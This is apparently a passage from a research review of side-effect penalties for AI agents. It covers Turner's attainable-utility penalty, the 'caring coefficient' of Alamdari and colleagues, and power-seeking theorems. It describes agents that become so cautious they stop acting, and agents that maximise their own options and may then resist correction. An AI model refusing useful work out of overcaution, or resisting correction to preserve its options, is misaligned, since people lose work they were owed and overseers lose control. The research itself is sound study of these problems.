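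In a separate sweep of λ on the easier levels, the default of 0.1 gave 98% of the unpenalised agents' reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 the agents became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. Standing still always has a penalty of zero, so it may be the best policy at these values. If a task gives a reward of 1 and takes ten actions that each change the auxiliary value by 0.1, then ignoring discounting, the total penalty exceeds the reward once λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues also suggest that a large penalty can make an agent stop acting before it finds a careful way to do the task, in which case increasing λ more slowly might help.

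Language-model agents can have the same problem. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on rule-based penalties with no reward for the outcome ended with a success rate of zero in every run. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid choosing λ in advance by raising it after harmful actions and lowering it after safe ones. Their penalty has the same form as Turner and colleagues' but uses scores from weaker language models in place of Q-values, so their experiments don't test the effect of preserving reachable states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites reachability penalties as a precedent but instead trains language models on examples of actions they must not take.

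### Whose options count

In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that these methods count only the agent's own future abilities. In their main test world, two agents need the same key to enter a factory. An agent that leaves with the key preserves its own options but prevents the other agent from entering.

The alternative adds other agents' returns, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's reward. The table shows the results when both agents worked at the same time. Each step gives a reward of -1, so returns closer to zero are better.

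| Caring coefficient | Acting agent's return | Other agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the returns. Giving back the key lowers the acting agent's return by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the other agent go first lowers one return by 8 and raises the other by 8, so the coefficient must exceed 1. Here, too, the added term sets a fixed rate for trading the agent's own return against the other's. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a later version without new experiments, rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where others can still use their skills. It describes the coefficient as a budget for how much reward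 the agent will give up.

The approach needs estimates of what other agents value, and Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain them. The other agents' returns may also be on different scales. Krakovna and colleagues' baseline partly answers the objection by removing the incentive to take a person's food. But it would not make the agent give back the key if the agent could still complete its own future tasks while holding it.

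In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) concede that an agent that shares its environment with people perhaps shouldn't maximise its own ability to pursue goals, since it may then resist correction. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats this objection to maximising the agent's own options and protects others with a veto on actions, which, unlike a penalty, no task reward can outweigh.

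### When keeping options open is the right choice

The same 2022 paper by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also gives a reason to reward an agent for its options. It considers an agent that doesn't yet know its true task and has a fixed chance p of learning it at each step. Until then, the best policy maximises

(1 − p) · (average reward of s over the possible tasks) + p · (average best return from s over the possible tasks)

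with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The future-task reward is approximately a special case. The weight on future tasks is then a matter of fact, because it depends on when the next task will arrive. If a designer expects it after 100 steps on average but it takes 10,000, the second term is about 100 times too heavy relative to the first. The excess is a bias, and if no further task ever comes, so is the whole term.

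An agent may also keep its options open without an added reward term. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor with one exit and a hall with three. All the exits are equally far away, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. The best exit is through the hall in three out of four tasks, so agents trained from scratch on these tasks will usually go there.

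To test for a lasting bias towards the hall, the experimenter would therefore have to put equal rewards at the corridor's exit and one of the hall's exits, and leave the hall's other two exits empty. If the best reward were in the hall, a fine-tuned agent could head there without any such bias. When the rewards are equal, an agent trained only on the task reward has no reason to prefer the hall, however many goals it practised beforehand. With the plain future-task reward, even a small β would make it choose the hall every time, because it can reach more goals from there.
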